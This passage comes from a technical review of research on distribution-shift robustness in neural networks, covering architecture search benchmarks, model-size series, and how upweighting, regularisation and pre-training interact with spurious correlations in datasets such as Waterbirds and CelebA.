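Ho and colleagues compare their average spreads with a gain of 1.9 points from a specialised training method, and conclude that architecture has a considerable influence. The comparison is uneven, because the spread runs from the worst network to the best, while the 1.9 points are an improvement over an ordinary baseline. Nobody would deploy the worst of 1,000 designs, so a fairer measure of architecture's effect is the gain over a design that someone would have chosen anyway, for example because of its high ID accuracy.

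An earlier experiment on small CNNs allows that calculation. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space. These networks repeat a small block with six connections, each of which can be a convolution of one of two sizes, an averaging step, a direct link or nothing. They trained each network separately with the same recipe, so weight sharing did not affect the results. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best network had an average accuracy of 58.6%. Search programs that optimized only for accuracy on clean images found networks that scored 55.5% to 56.9% on the corrupted ones. Choosing the best architecture for corrupted images would therefore have added 1.7 to 3 points, close to the gain from the training method.

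Jung and colleagues also report that accuracy ranged from about 20% to 40% among networks with equal parameter counts, but this was under adversarial attacks. On ordinary corruptions, they found that how architectures ranked on one corruption was mostly unrelated to how they ranked on another. An architecture that performs well on noisy images may perform badly on foggy ones, so a large spread in accuracy on each shift does not imply that one architecture would do well on all of them.

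Differences in ID accuracy also explain some, but not all, of the OOD spread in OoD-ViT-NAS. In the small space, ID accuracy varies by 2.25 points, the gap between a network at 79.5% and one at 81.75%. If two such networks followed a trend with slope 1 on the logit scale, and the first scored 50% on a shifted test, the second would score 53.6%. That 3.6-point difference is a large part of the average OOD spread of 4.86 points. The same calculation gives about 1.4 points for the tiny space and 1 point for the base space, well below the observed spreads of 3.81 and 2.74.

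Chance may account for some of the rest. The spread on ImageNet-D is 8 to 10 points in every search space, but the dataset has only about 4,800 pictures, divided among three kinds of change. With 1,600 pictures and an accuracy of 15%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the best and worst of 1,000 networks can differ by several standard errors by chance alone. The real effect of chance is smaller than this suggests, because the networks are tested on the same pictures and share weights. Still, the lack of any useful predictor on ImageNet-D is what one would expect if much of its spread were noise.

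Sharing weights causes a further problem because each group of 1,000 networks comes from a single training run. D'Amour and colleagues found that such runs can differ on shifted data. If a supernet learned a misleading feature, many of its networks would share it, and a second run might change which designs look robust. The benchmark cannot show how often that happens. To find out, researchers would have to train several supernets, or train a sample of the designs separately with several random seeds.

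### Does ID accuracy stop being a guide?

Ho and colleagues found only moderate rank correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, except on ImageNet-P, whose pictures differ least from ordinary photographs. They also split the range of parameter counts into 30 bands and chose the design with the highest ID accuracy in each. These designs were generally not the best on shifted images. Ho and colleagues conclude that design lessons drawn from ID accuracy may not carry over to OOD accuracy.

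This does not contradict the linear trends in the large surveys, because the range of ID accuracy here is so narrow. If networks scattered by one point in either direction around a perfectly regular trend, the scatter would hardly affect the ranking of networks with ID accuracies from 40% to 80%, but it would largely determine the ranking of networks within half a point of each other, as in the base space. Choosing the top network in a narrow band also favours networks that were lucky on the ID test, and that luck may not extend to other tests.

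The low correlations matter, however, when choosing among similar designs. If candidates are within about a point of each other in in-distribution accuracy, a slightly higher score is a weak reason to expect better accuracy under shift.

### Width or simply size?

The benchmark varied some dimensions more than others. In the small search space, embedding dimension ranges from 320 to 448, an increase of 40%, while depth ranges from 12 to 14 layers, an increase of only 17%. With the other settings at their middle values, the increase in embedding dimension adds about 73% to the weights in each layer, while the two extra layers add 17% to the total. Embedding dimension was therefore the main source of differences in network size, and its high correlation may partly reflect the advantage of having more parameters.

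The figures for heads and MLP ratio have a similar weakness. Each layer can have its own number of heads, but Ho and colleagues describe a network by the average over its layers. If each of 13 layers gets 5, 6 or 7 heads at random, the average nearly always falls between 5.5 and 6.5. A dimension that varies this little cannot have much effect on a ranking, even if larger changes would.

Depth may also matter mostly in networks shallower than these. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that deeper language models were generally better at combining familiar words and structures in new ways, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Every network in OoD-ViT-NAS has at least 12 layers.

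To compare the dimensions at more similar sizes, Ho and colleagues trained five versions of a standard ViT separately. They used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and tested the networks on ImageNet-R:

| Change to the network | Parameters | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 million | 41.6% |
| Embedding dimension from 768 to 840 | 98.6 million | 48.3% |
| Heads from 12 to 128 | 87.5 million | 43.5% |
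| Fully connected width from 3,072 to 3,840 | 101.7 million | 42.6% |
| Layers from 12 to 16 | 115.9 million | 37.8% |

The wider network beat the deeper one by 10.5 points with fewer parameters, so total size cannot explain the gap. This is the best evidence in the study for width over depth. But the table gives only one score per network, without repeated runs. It also omits in-distribution accuracy, so the gain could reflect better object recognition in general. The extra layers may also have made training harder. When Chen and colleagues trained ViTs of different depths with one recipe, even ImageNet accuracy rose with depth only up to a point and then fell.

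Ho and colleagues also list the same ImageNet-R score, 48.28%, for a widened Swin as for the widened ViT. Their appendix documents only the ViT experiment, so the Swin score may be a copying mistake and is weak evidence that width improves robustness.

### The high-frequency explanation

Ho and colleagues suggest that width helps a ViT learn high-frequency patterns, which are rapid changes in brightness or colour such as edges and fine texture. To test this, they used a Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, to remove everything coarser than a chosen limit from the ImageNet-R images. They tested 1,000 networks on the filtered images at four limits. Networks with a larger embedding dimension were more accurate at every limit, while increasing the other dimensions did not help.

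The result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it. Wider networks were already more accurate on the unfiltered pictures, so they might do better on filtered ones for other reasons. A stronger test would compare wide and narrow networks with equal accuracy on unfiltered pictures, or check whether the advantage of width disappears when only the fine patterns are removed.

Relying on fine detail can also hurt robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained a ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not indicate the class, and its corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Learning more fine patterns may not help on noise, even if it helps on drawings and sculptures.

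Width has no general theoretical advantage either. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) studies fully connected networks that could solve a task by combining simple parts. It derives an upper limit on the share of weight settings that solve the task this way, among all those that fit the training data. For a task with three parts and a network with three layers, the limit is 0.07% at a width of 10 and 0.01% at a width of 20. The limit also shrinks as the network gets deeper than the task requires. The argument treats every fitting solution as equally likely, but real training is more likely to find some solutions than others.

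### Depth in convolutional networks

The older evidence for depth comes mainly from CNNs on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that larger versions of two CNN families did better on ImageNet-C, and by more than their clean accuracy would explain. Replacing DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-161 cut the corruption error from 73.4 to 66.4 and the relative corruption error from 92.8 to 84.6. Replacing ResNeXt-50 with ResNeXt-101 cut the relative corruption error from 88.6 to 80.1.

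Gojić and colleagues cite these results as evidence that deeper networks are more robust. But DenseNet-161 is wider as well as deeper than DenseNet-121, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth. VGG-11 and VGG-19 differ more purely in depth, and the eight extra layers in VGG-19 lowered clean error by 3.4 points and corruption error by 4.6. Adding batch normalisation layers to VGG-19 lowered clean error by less (1.8 points) but corruption error by more (7.3 points).

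The pattern of connections between layers also mattered. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. This network made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower corruption error (73.4 against 76.7).

*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used supernets to separate the effects of different CNN dimensions. The researchers drew 600 networks of varying size from three supernets, then another 600 in which they varied one factor at a time. Larger networks were more robust to ImageNet-C and similar test sets. Adding layers to the last stage improved resistance to adversarial attacks, but the effect of total depth was ambiguous. Larger filters also improved resistance to attacks but had no clear effect on robustness to corruptions. As in OoD-ViT-NAS, size predicted accuracy on shifted images better than depth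 did.

Tang and colleagues also trained 49 hand-designed networks for 100 epochs with the same augmentation. They concluded that CNNs handle natural noise better than transformers of comparable size, but that ranking depends heavily on the training recipe. With the shared settings, a ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% on ImageNet and scored 30.0 on their ImageNet-C scale (higher is better). With a recipe designed for ViTs, it reached 75.1% and 41.5, practically the same ImageNet-C score as ResNet-50 (41.4).

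Other changes in training helped one architecture far more than another. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet raised the ViT's ImageNet-C score by 20 points and ResNet-50's by 1.3. Switching to the AdamW optimiser raised the score of MobileNetV3, a small CNN, from 30.2 to 36.5, but usually made ordinary CNNs less robust. A ranking of depths or widths could therefore change with the training recipe.

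### Searches aimed at robustness

Recent architecture searches have targeted robustness directly, but mostly for problems other than ordinary shifts in images. *NodeNAS* (2025) searches for graph neural networks that generalise under distribution shift and lets their structure vary from node to node, but depth and width have different effects in these networks than in image networks. *HERCULES* (2026) catalogues searches for networks that withstand adversarial attacks or hardware noise. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that such searches may not help with ordinary shifts. When they searched for accuracy under a simple attack instead of clean accuracy, the networks they found resisted most attacks better but did slightly worse on corrupted images.

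*Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) searches for the best structure for a small helper network rather than the classifier. The helper sets the weight of each training example when some labels are wrong and some classes are rare. Because it affects only how the classifier learns, its structure is part of the training method.

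## Larger and smaller models of the same family

A size series is a set of networks of one design that differ in depth, width or both. The largest network may have ten or more times as many parameters as the smallest, a much wider range than in the architecture-search benchmarks. Researchers can use such a series to test whether larger networks have higher OOD accuracy and, separately, whether they are more robust than their ID accuracy predicts. The random-feature theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues suggests that larger networks have higher OOD accuracy but are no more robust than their ID accuracy predicts.

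### Size, data and schedule in one CNN family

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) varied model size together with the amount of data and the length of training. It compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times wider. The researchers trained each network on all 25 combinations of five dataset sizes, from 1.28 million to 13 million images, and five schedules, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million steps. They used images from the larger version of ImageNet, then repeated the experiment with Google's JFT image collection. They fine-tuned every network on standard ImageNet and tested it on shifted datasets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and video frames.

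With the same data and schedule, the larger network could cut errors on shifted images by 5% to 20% in relative terms, so an error rate of 50% would fall to between 47.5% and 40%. Increasing both the data and the training steps about tenfold cut the larger network's errors by 20% to 30%. Djolonga and colleagues conclude that scale outweighed the other factors they studied, such as the resolution of the test images. But they use "scale" to mean both the amount of data and the size of the model, so their result does not show that architecture matters more than training method.

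The advantage of size also depended on the data. The longest schedule went through the smallest set of images about 900 times, but through the largest only about 90 times. After very long training on anything less than the full 13 million images, the larger network could make more errors than the smaller one. Djolonga and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. The effect was much weaker with JFT.

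*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports a steadier benefit from size when the training set is very large. After pre-training on 300 million images, both ResNets and ViTs made fewer errors on altered images as they grew, over a size range of up to a factor of 100. The ViTs improved faster with size, so the gap between the two families depended on the size at which they were compared.

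Those results concern raw accuracy. On the second question, Djolonga and colleagues report that larger models and more data improved OOD performance disproportionately, while ImageNet accuracy rose only slightly. That could happen without any gain in effective robustness. Dünkel and colleagues fitted lines relating accuracy on shifted images to ImageNet accuracy for 16 models in CNS-Bench, their test with graded shifts. The slopes ranged from 0.5 to 2.5, depending on the kind and strength of the shift. At those slopes, a model that gains 2 points on ImageNet should gain 1 to 5 points on shifted images just by staying on the line.

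Djolonga and colleagues also built a test that partly corrects for overall accuracy. They pasted 614 objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied each object's position, size and angle. For each network, they divided the accuracy at each position by a value close to the network's best. The larger network's accuracy varied less across positions, and extra pre-training data reduced the variation further, especially in the larger network. Like other accuracy ratios, though, this one does not measure effective robustness.

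### Two size series with different results

CNS-Bench includes five sizes of DeiT3 and five ResNets. The "No shift" and "Strongest shift" columns give accuracy on the benchmark's generated images, and the last column gives the relative corruption error (lower is better).

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | No shift | Strongest shift | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, small | 22 million | 81.3% | 92% | 77% | 0.747 |
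| DeiT3, medium | 39 million | 82.9% | 92% | 78% | 0.758 |
| DeiT3, base | 87 million | 83.7% | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| DeiT3, large | 304 million | 84.6% | 91% | 80% | 0.574 |
| DeiT3, huge | 632 million | 85.1% | 92% | 81% | 0.582 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 71.5% | 90% | 72% | 0.954 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 million | 76.4% | 91% | 75% | 0.843 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 80.2% | 91% | 72% | 0.945 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 81.3% | 90% | 73% | 0.842 |
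| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 81.7% | 89% | 73% | 0.790 |

Larger DeiT3 models were more accurate under the strongest shift, by about a point with each increase in size. Relative error improved less regularly, falling sharply between the medium and base models and rising slightly at the largest size.

Larger ResNets were barely more accurate under shift than smaller ones. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, ImageNet accuracy rose by 10.2 points, but accuracy under the strongest shift rose by only one point. The relative error still improved by 17%, partly because ResNet-152 did slightly worse on the unshifted pictures and so had less accuracy to lose. Dünkel and colleagues describe the larger ResNets as more robust because their accuracy dropped less. ResNet-34 was the most accurate of the five on the shifted pictures.

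Other families in the benchmark stopped improving at different sizes. ConvNeXt's accuracy under the strongest shift rose from 77% in the tiny version to 80% in the small one, then stayed at 79% to 80% in the two larger versions. DINOv2, a family of ViTs pre-trained without labels, peaked at 86% in its large version and fell to 84% in its giant one.

Size did not reliably help on two natural shifts either. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports results for ordinary classifiers of several sizes, each trained with various learning rates and strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights. On satellite images, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but even larger models brought no further improvement. Size had no effect on the tissue slides of Camelyon17.

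The smaller model in a family can even have higher OOD accuracy. *OODBench* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both images and text. On hard OOD images from three collections, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 80.6%, 64.0% and 81.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 77.7%, 57.6% and 75.4%. The larger version was slightly better on a fourth collection.

### What the partial correlation can show

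Dünkel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of size from that of ID accuracy with a partial correlation. An ordinary correlation between size and OOD accuracy can arise simply because both rise with ID accuracy. To remove that influence, one fits a line that predicts size from ID accuracy and another that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The partial correlation is the correlation between what the two lines leave unexplained. It can be calculated directly from the three ordinary correlations:

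partial correlation = (r(size, OOD) − r(size, ID) · r(OOD, ID)) ÷ √((1 − r(size, ID)²) · (1 − r(OOD, ID)²))

A positive value means that larger models tend to do better under shift than their ID accuracy predicts, and a negative value means that they tend to do worse. Dünkel and colleagues report a significantly negative value of −0.358 for DeiT3. They conclude that higher ID accuracy, not the number of parameters, explains the larger models' gains.

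The figure is weak evidence if it comes from only the five DeiT3 models. Dünkel and colleagues do not state the number of data points. With five models and one variable held fixed, chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero 64% of the time. The value would have to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to meet the usual 5% significance threshold. Counting each of the 14 shifts separately at each of five strengths would give 350 data points, but they would still come from only five networks.

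Partial correlations are also unstable when size and ID accuracy rise almost together, as they do here. Suppose ID accuracy correlates at 0.95 with both size and OOD accuracy. The partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy is then −0.33 if their raw correlation is 0.87, but +0.38 if it is 0.94. Applying the formula to the five models' published ImageNet accuracies and their corruption errors without the subtraction gives partial correlations of +0.88 with the parameter count and +0.58 with its logarithm. Neither reaches 0.95, so the DeiT3 series does not show whether size helps at equal ID accuracy.

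The answer also depends on which images count as in-distribution. DeiT3's accuracy on the generated images without a shift stayed at 91% to 92% at every model size, so measured against those images, the whole 4-point gain under the strongest shift looks like effective robustness. Its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs rose by 3.8 points across the same sizes, which could account for most or all of the gain.

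### Language models compared at equal ID accuracy

Experiments with language models can control ID accuracy more directly, by fine-tuning each model on different amounts of data. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* with five sizes of BERT, a transformer for text. The smallest had 2 layers and an embedding dimension of 128, and the largest had 24 layers and an embedding dimension of 1,024. The researchers plotted a curve of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each size, so they could compare two sizes at the same ID accuracy even if one needed more examples to reach it.

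They used 14 data sets and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), judging whether a review is positive (sentiment), and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They also varied two parts of the training method. One was the amount of pre-training text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The other was the method of adaptation, either ordinary fine-tuning or fine-tuning with the task phrased as a natural-language prompt. The table gives the effect on average OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy:

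| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Little effect | Higher | Little effect |
| More pre-training text | Higher | Higher | No significant effect |
| Fine-tuning with prompts | Higher with few examples | Higher with few examples | Not tested |

Larger models needed fewer training examples on all three tasks, but they were more robust at equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy only on sentiment analysis. The results for natural language inference and question answering fit the theory that increasing size moves models along a common line relating ID to out-of-distribution accuracy. The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for natural language inference and 130 for sentiment analysis.

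The averages also hid a case in which larger models had lower effective robustness. When models learned sentiment from single sentences and were tested on whole paragraphs, the larger ones did better on sentences but not on paragraphs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the change in text length, which the extra parameters did not help the models handle. They also chose each model's settings by its ID accuracy, which can miss versions that do better under shift.

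*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports that GPT models with billions of parameters had higher effective robustness than smaller models when both learned from a few examples with prompts. The GPT models also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examines models that search for documents by comparing vectors. On both Chinese and English tests, the models' out-of-distribution robustness rose smoothly with the number of parameters, but more slowly than their performance on the ordinary task.

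### Distractors and unusual input

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested how irrelevant text in the prompt affects reasoning models. Its benchmark combines 11 data sets on search, reasoning, tool use, and behaviour such as social bias. Each question appears alone, after random documents, after an unrelated conversation, or with a hard distractor, which is a text that looks related to the question but does not help answer it. The score on questions shown alone serves as the in-distribution measure, though Qwen3's training data are not public, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the prompts with irrelevant text were to the models.

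The comparison covered six Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores with distractors generally rose with size, but the main increase came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion models performed almost identically. The drop from the clean score was smaller in larger models, though it did not shrink at every step. Because clean scores also changed, the series is mainly evidence about raw performance.

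Two other Qwen3 models in the study allow a rough comparison at equal clean performance:

| Prompt | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Random documents | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Unrelated conversation | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| Hard distractor | 32.7 | 35.0 |

The larger model scored 2.3 to 4.7 points higher with distractors, which suggests some robustness beyond its clean score. But the two models differ in more than size, because the larger one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The gap is also uncertain. In Lee and colleagues' training experiments, what appear to be the same two models start from 24.6 and 41.6 with hard distractors, but Lee and colleagues give no matching clean scores.

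*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports a similar flattening when a program splits familiar text into unusual tokens. On mathematics problems in several languages, the relative loss fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as models grew. Most of the overall improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, with less from 8 to 14 billion. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model often failed to follow instructions, which made its robustness scores unreliable. Part of the improvement from 4 to 8 billion may therefore reflect a basic ability to do the test rather than greater robustness.

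### What else changes with size

Deliberate attacks are a different test, because the attacker chooses the change to make the model fail. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 36 vision models, attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points per tenfold increase in training data.

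Those two figures come from separate fits, and larger models had usually been trained on more data (the correlation between model size and data size was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the effect of size fell only slightly, to 12.5 points, but the effect of data fell to 0.46 points. The joint fit also did not account for the models coming from many families with different objectives and recipes. The problem applies equally to ordinary shifts, which made up two of the six "attack" categories (ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R).

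More data can raise either raw accuracy or effective robustness, depending on what is added. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), more examples from the same distribution do not change effective robustness on natural image shifts. But if a larger model in the same family was also trained on images from a new source, its effective robustness could be higher because of those images rather than its size.

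A fixed training schedule may also stop a large network too early or, as with the larger ResNet on little data, run so long that the network overfits.

Developers often strengthen regularisation as networks grow, because larger networks can memorise their training data more easily. Training recipes for ViTs, for example, commonly skip random layers more often when the network is large. Part of any difference in robustness between sizes may therefore come from the regularisation. Using the same strength at every size does not fully solve the problem, since one strength may not suit every size. Trying several settings at every size, as in the experiments on satellite images and tissue slides, makes an unsuitable setting less likely to decide the result.

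Models of different sizes in the same family can also differ in the resolution of their input images or in how they divide them. The huge DeiT3 cuts each image into patches 14 pixels wide, while the smaller versions use 16, so it processes 256 patches instead of 196. Djolonga and colleagues found that testing small ResNets and EfficientNets at higher resolution, sometimes after brief retraining, could substantially improve their accuracy on video frames but did not help the larger models. Some of the larger models' apparent advantage on those frames therefore came from how the researchers had prepared the images.

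Even a series without these differences may not show which aspect of size matters. ResNet-101x3 is both deeper and wider than ResNet-50, and the BERT models also vary in both, so comparing these models cannot confirm or refute the evidence from OoD-ViT-NAS that width helps more than depth.

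## How model size interacts with training when data contain spurious correlations

In the size series, larger models often did better on shifted data, though not reliably. Theory predicts a possible exception when the training data contain a spurious correlation, because a large network might rely on the misleading feature and memorise the few examples that contradict it. Researchers have tested this mainly with pictures of birds and celebrities.

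### The Waterbirds test

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds data set by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training pictures, about 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and about 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of each group, which shows how well a network could do by looking only at the background:

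| Group | Training pictures | Correct by background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| All | 4,795 | 4,555 (95.0%) |

Such a network would have 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy, because it would misclassify every bird on an unusual background.

The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water, including 642 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Their ResNet-50, fine-tuned with ERM, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by about half a point.

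The same ResNet-50 classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it often misclassified new minority pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in ERM models on other data with strong spurious correlations.

### Larger models with an upweighted minority

A common remedy is to multiply each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all groups count equally. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy at different model sizes in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.

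They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. For CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed the pictures through a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features, and trained only a final layer on these. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

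| Training and size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Minority upweighted, best small model | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Minority upweighted, models that fit every training example | Fell below 40% | 57.6% at best |
| ERM, all sizes | Below 50% | About 56% |

Average accuracy rose with model size in both data sets, so selecting on average accuracy alone would have favored a large model. Under ERM, no model size did well on the worst group. When the minority was upweighted, the best worst-group results came from models too small to fit all the training data. These were the narrowest network on CelebA and a model with 90 random features on Waterbirds.

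Only the CelebA experiment enlarged a whole deep network, and it changed only the width of one CNN design. The results show that greater size can do harm, but not how often it does so in other architectures.

### Why memorising the minority can be cheaper

Sagawa and colleagues explain the harm by comparing the ways a model can fit the training data. A small model cannot memorise individual pictures. If it relies on the background, it gets the minority groups wrong, and upweighting makes those errors count for more in the training loss. It therefore does better by learning to recognise the bird.

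A large model can classify most pictures by background and memorise the 240 exceptions. It could instead learn the bird's shape, but shape may be harder to read than background. Suppose, for illustration, that the best rule based on shape misclassifies 10% of the training pictures. The model would then have to memorise about 480 pictures, twice as many. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, the model will rely on the background.

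To make this precise, they analyse a linear model with one true feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The noise works like a fingerprint, since each training example has its own random pattern. By putting weight on that pattern, the model can correct its answer for one example with almost no effect on the others. Each correction adds to the model's norm, the overall size of its weights. For models that use only one of the two informative features, the bounds are:

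squared norm using the spurious feature ≤ a + b · (number of minority examples) ÷ s

squared norm using the true feature ≥ c · (number of all examples) ÷ s

Here s is the noise variance, and a, b and c are positive constants. When the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature gives the smaller norm. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss moves towards the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit every example with a fixed margin. Upweighting does not change that solution, so it stops helping once a linear model is large enough to fit every example.

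The theorem built on these bounds shows that sufficiently large models have a worst-group accuracy of at most one third, but only if minority examples make up no more than one in 2,001 of the data. In Waterbirds they make up one in 20. Simulations suggest that the effect also occurs with less extreme imbalance. With a 10% minority and a spurious feature much clearer than the true one, the best small model reached 71.5% accuracy on the worst group, while large ones levelled off at about 45%. The harm from model size disappeared when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious feature was sufficiently noisy.

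If this explanation is right, removing majority examples should also help large models. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 224 Waterbirds pictures. Classifying by background would now be wrong for 112 of them, while the invented shape rule would be wrong for only about 22. After this change, larger models did better on both average and worst-group accuracy, whereas increasing model size had been harmful with upweighting. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 74.4% for the best small model trained on all the data with upweighting.

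### Regularisation can help or harm

Regularisation can prevent a large network from memorising the minority, but the result depends on the objective. The 2019 experiments compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-50 throughout and measured these worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

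| Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A network trained with ERM that can no longer fit all the training data does poorly on the minority groups, because errors there hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so the network has to learn features that work for every group. With the same architecture, early stopping therefore produced the worst result in the table under ERM and the best under group DRO.

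In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression trained with ordinary average loss. They prove that the weight penalty that minimises in-distribution loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation. They also show that a large random-feature model is equivalent to a regularised linear one, so model size and regularisation cannot be treated as independent.

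In the 2020 study, strong regularisation reduced the harm from increasing the size of upweighted models, but did not always remove it. With a strong weight penalty, larger models did better on Waterbirds, but a small model still had the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

### Ordinary training and pre-training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied size under ERM, without using group labels. Training without these labels is usual in practice, since developers often do not know which spurious features their data contain. They varied depth and width in three families of CNN (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and in BERT, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. The data were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" are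 a spurious clue to contradiction.

In these series, larger models trained from random weights did neither better nor worse on the worst group than smaller ones. With pre-training, larger models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made no clear difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pre-trained ResNet-18.

The 2020 paper found that larger size was harmful when the minority group was upweighted, so its results do not conflict with these findings, although its title seems to. Its ERM models did badly at every size, which agrees with the results of Pham and colleagues for networks trained from random weights. The theory of memorisation does not account for pre-training. A network that has already learned to recognise birds from ImageNet can use the true feature more easily, and a larger network may have learned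 that feature better. The gain therefore comes from size and pre-training together.

Even with these gains, ERM was not reliable. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for one of their ERM models, while group DRO had reached 84.6% in 2019.

LaBonte and colleagues found that class balancing also affects whether worst-group accuracy rises with model size. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a CNN, and five sizes of BERT, with and without balancing. Class balancing equalises the labels, such as waterbird and landbird, so it needs no information about backgrounds. With a suitable balancing method, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fit all the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased.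 Average accuracy rose with size in every case.

The suitable method for balancing classes depends on which class contains the small groups. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the two classes are equal in size would keep only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water, and this method lowered worst-group accuracy. The same method helped on CelebA because blond men belong to the smaller class, so none of them are discarded. Showing the smaller class more often keeps all the data, but in long training runs it led networks to overfit the few minority pictures they saw repeatedly.

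When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments from 2021 with class balancing, size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size without changing the trend, although larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve there. The effect of size can thus differ between CNN families even with similar training. Across these studies, the results for larger models are:

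| Training | Worst-group accuracy of larger models |
|---|---|
| Minority upweighted, weak regularisation | Lower |
| All groups cut to equal size | Higher |
| ERM from random weights | Little change |
| ERM after pre-training | Higher on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, little change on CelebA |
| Pre-training and suitable class balancing | Usually higher |

### Vision-language models and small transformers

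Newer models often classify images without training on the task. They compare a picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a jeep car" and choose the closest match, so any spurious correlation they rely on comes from their pre-training data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can suggest the wrong type of car.

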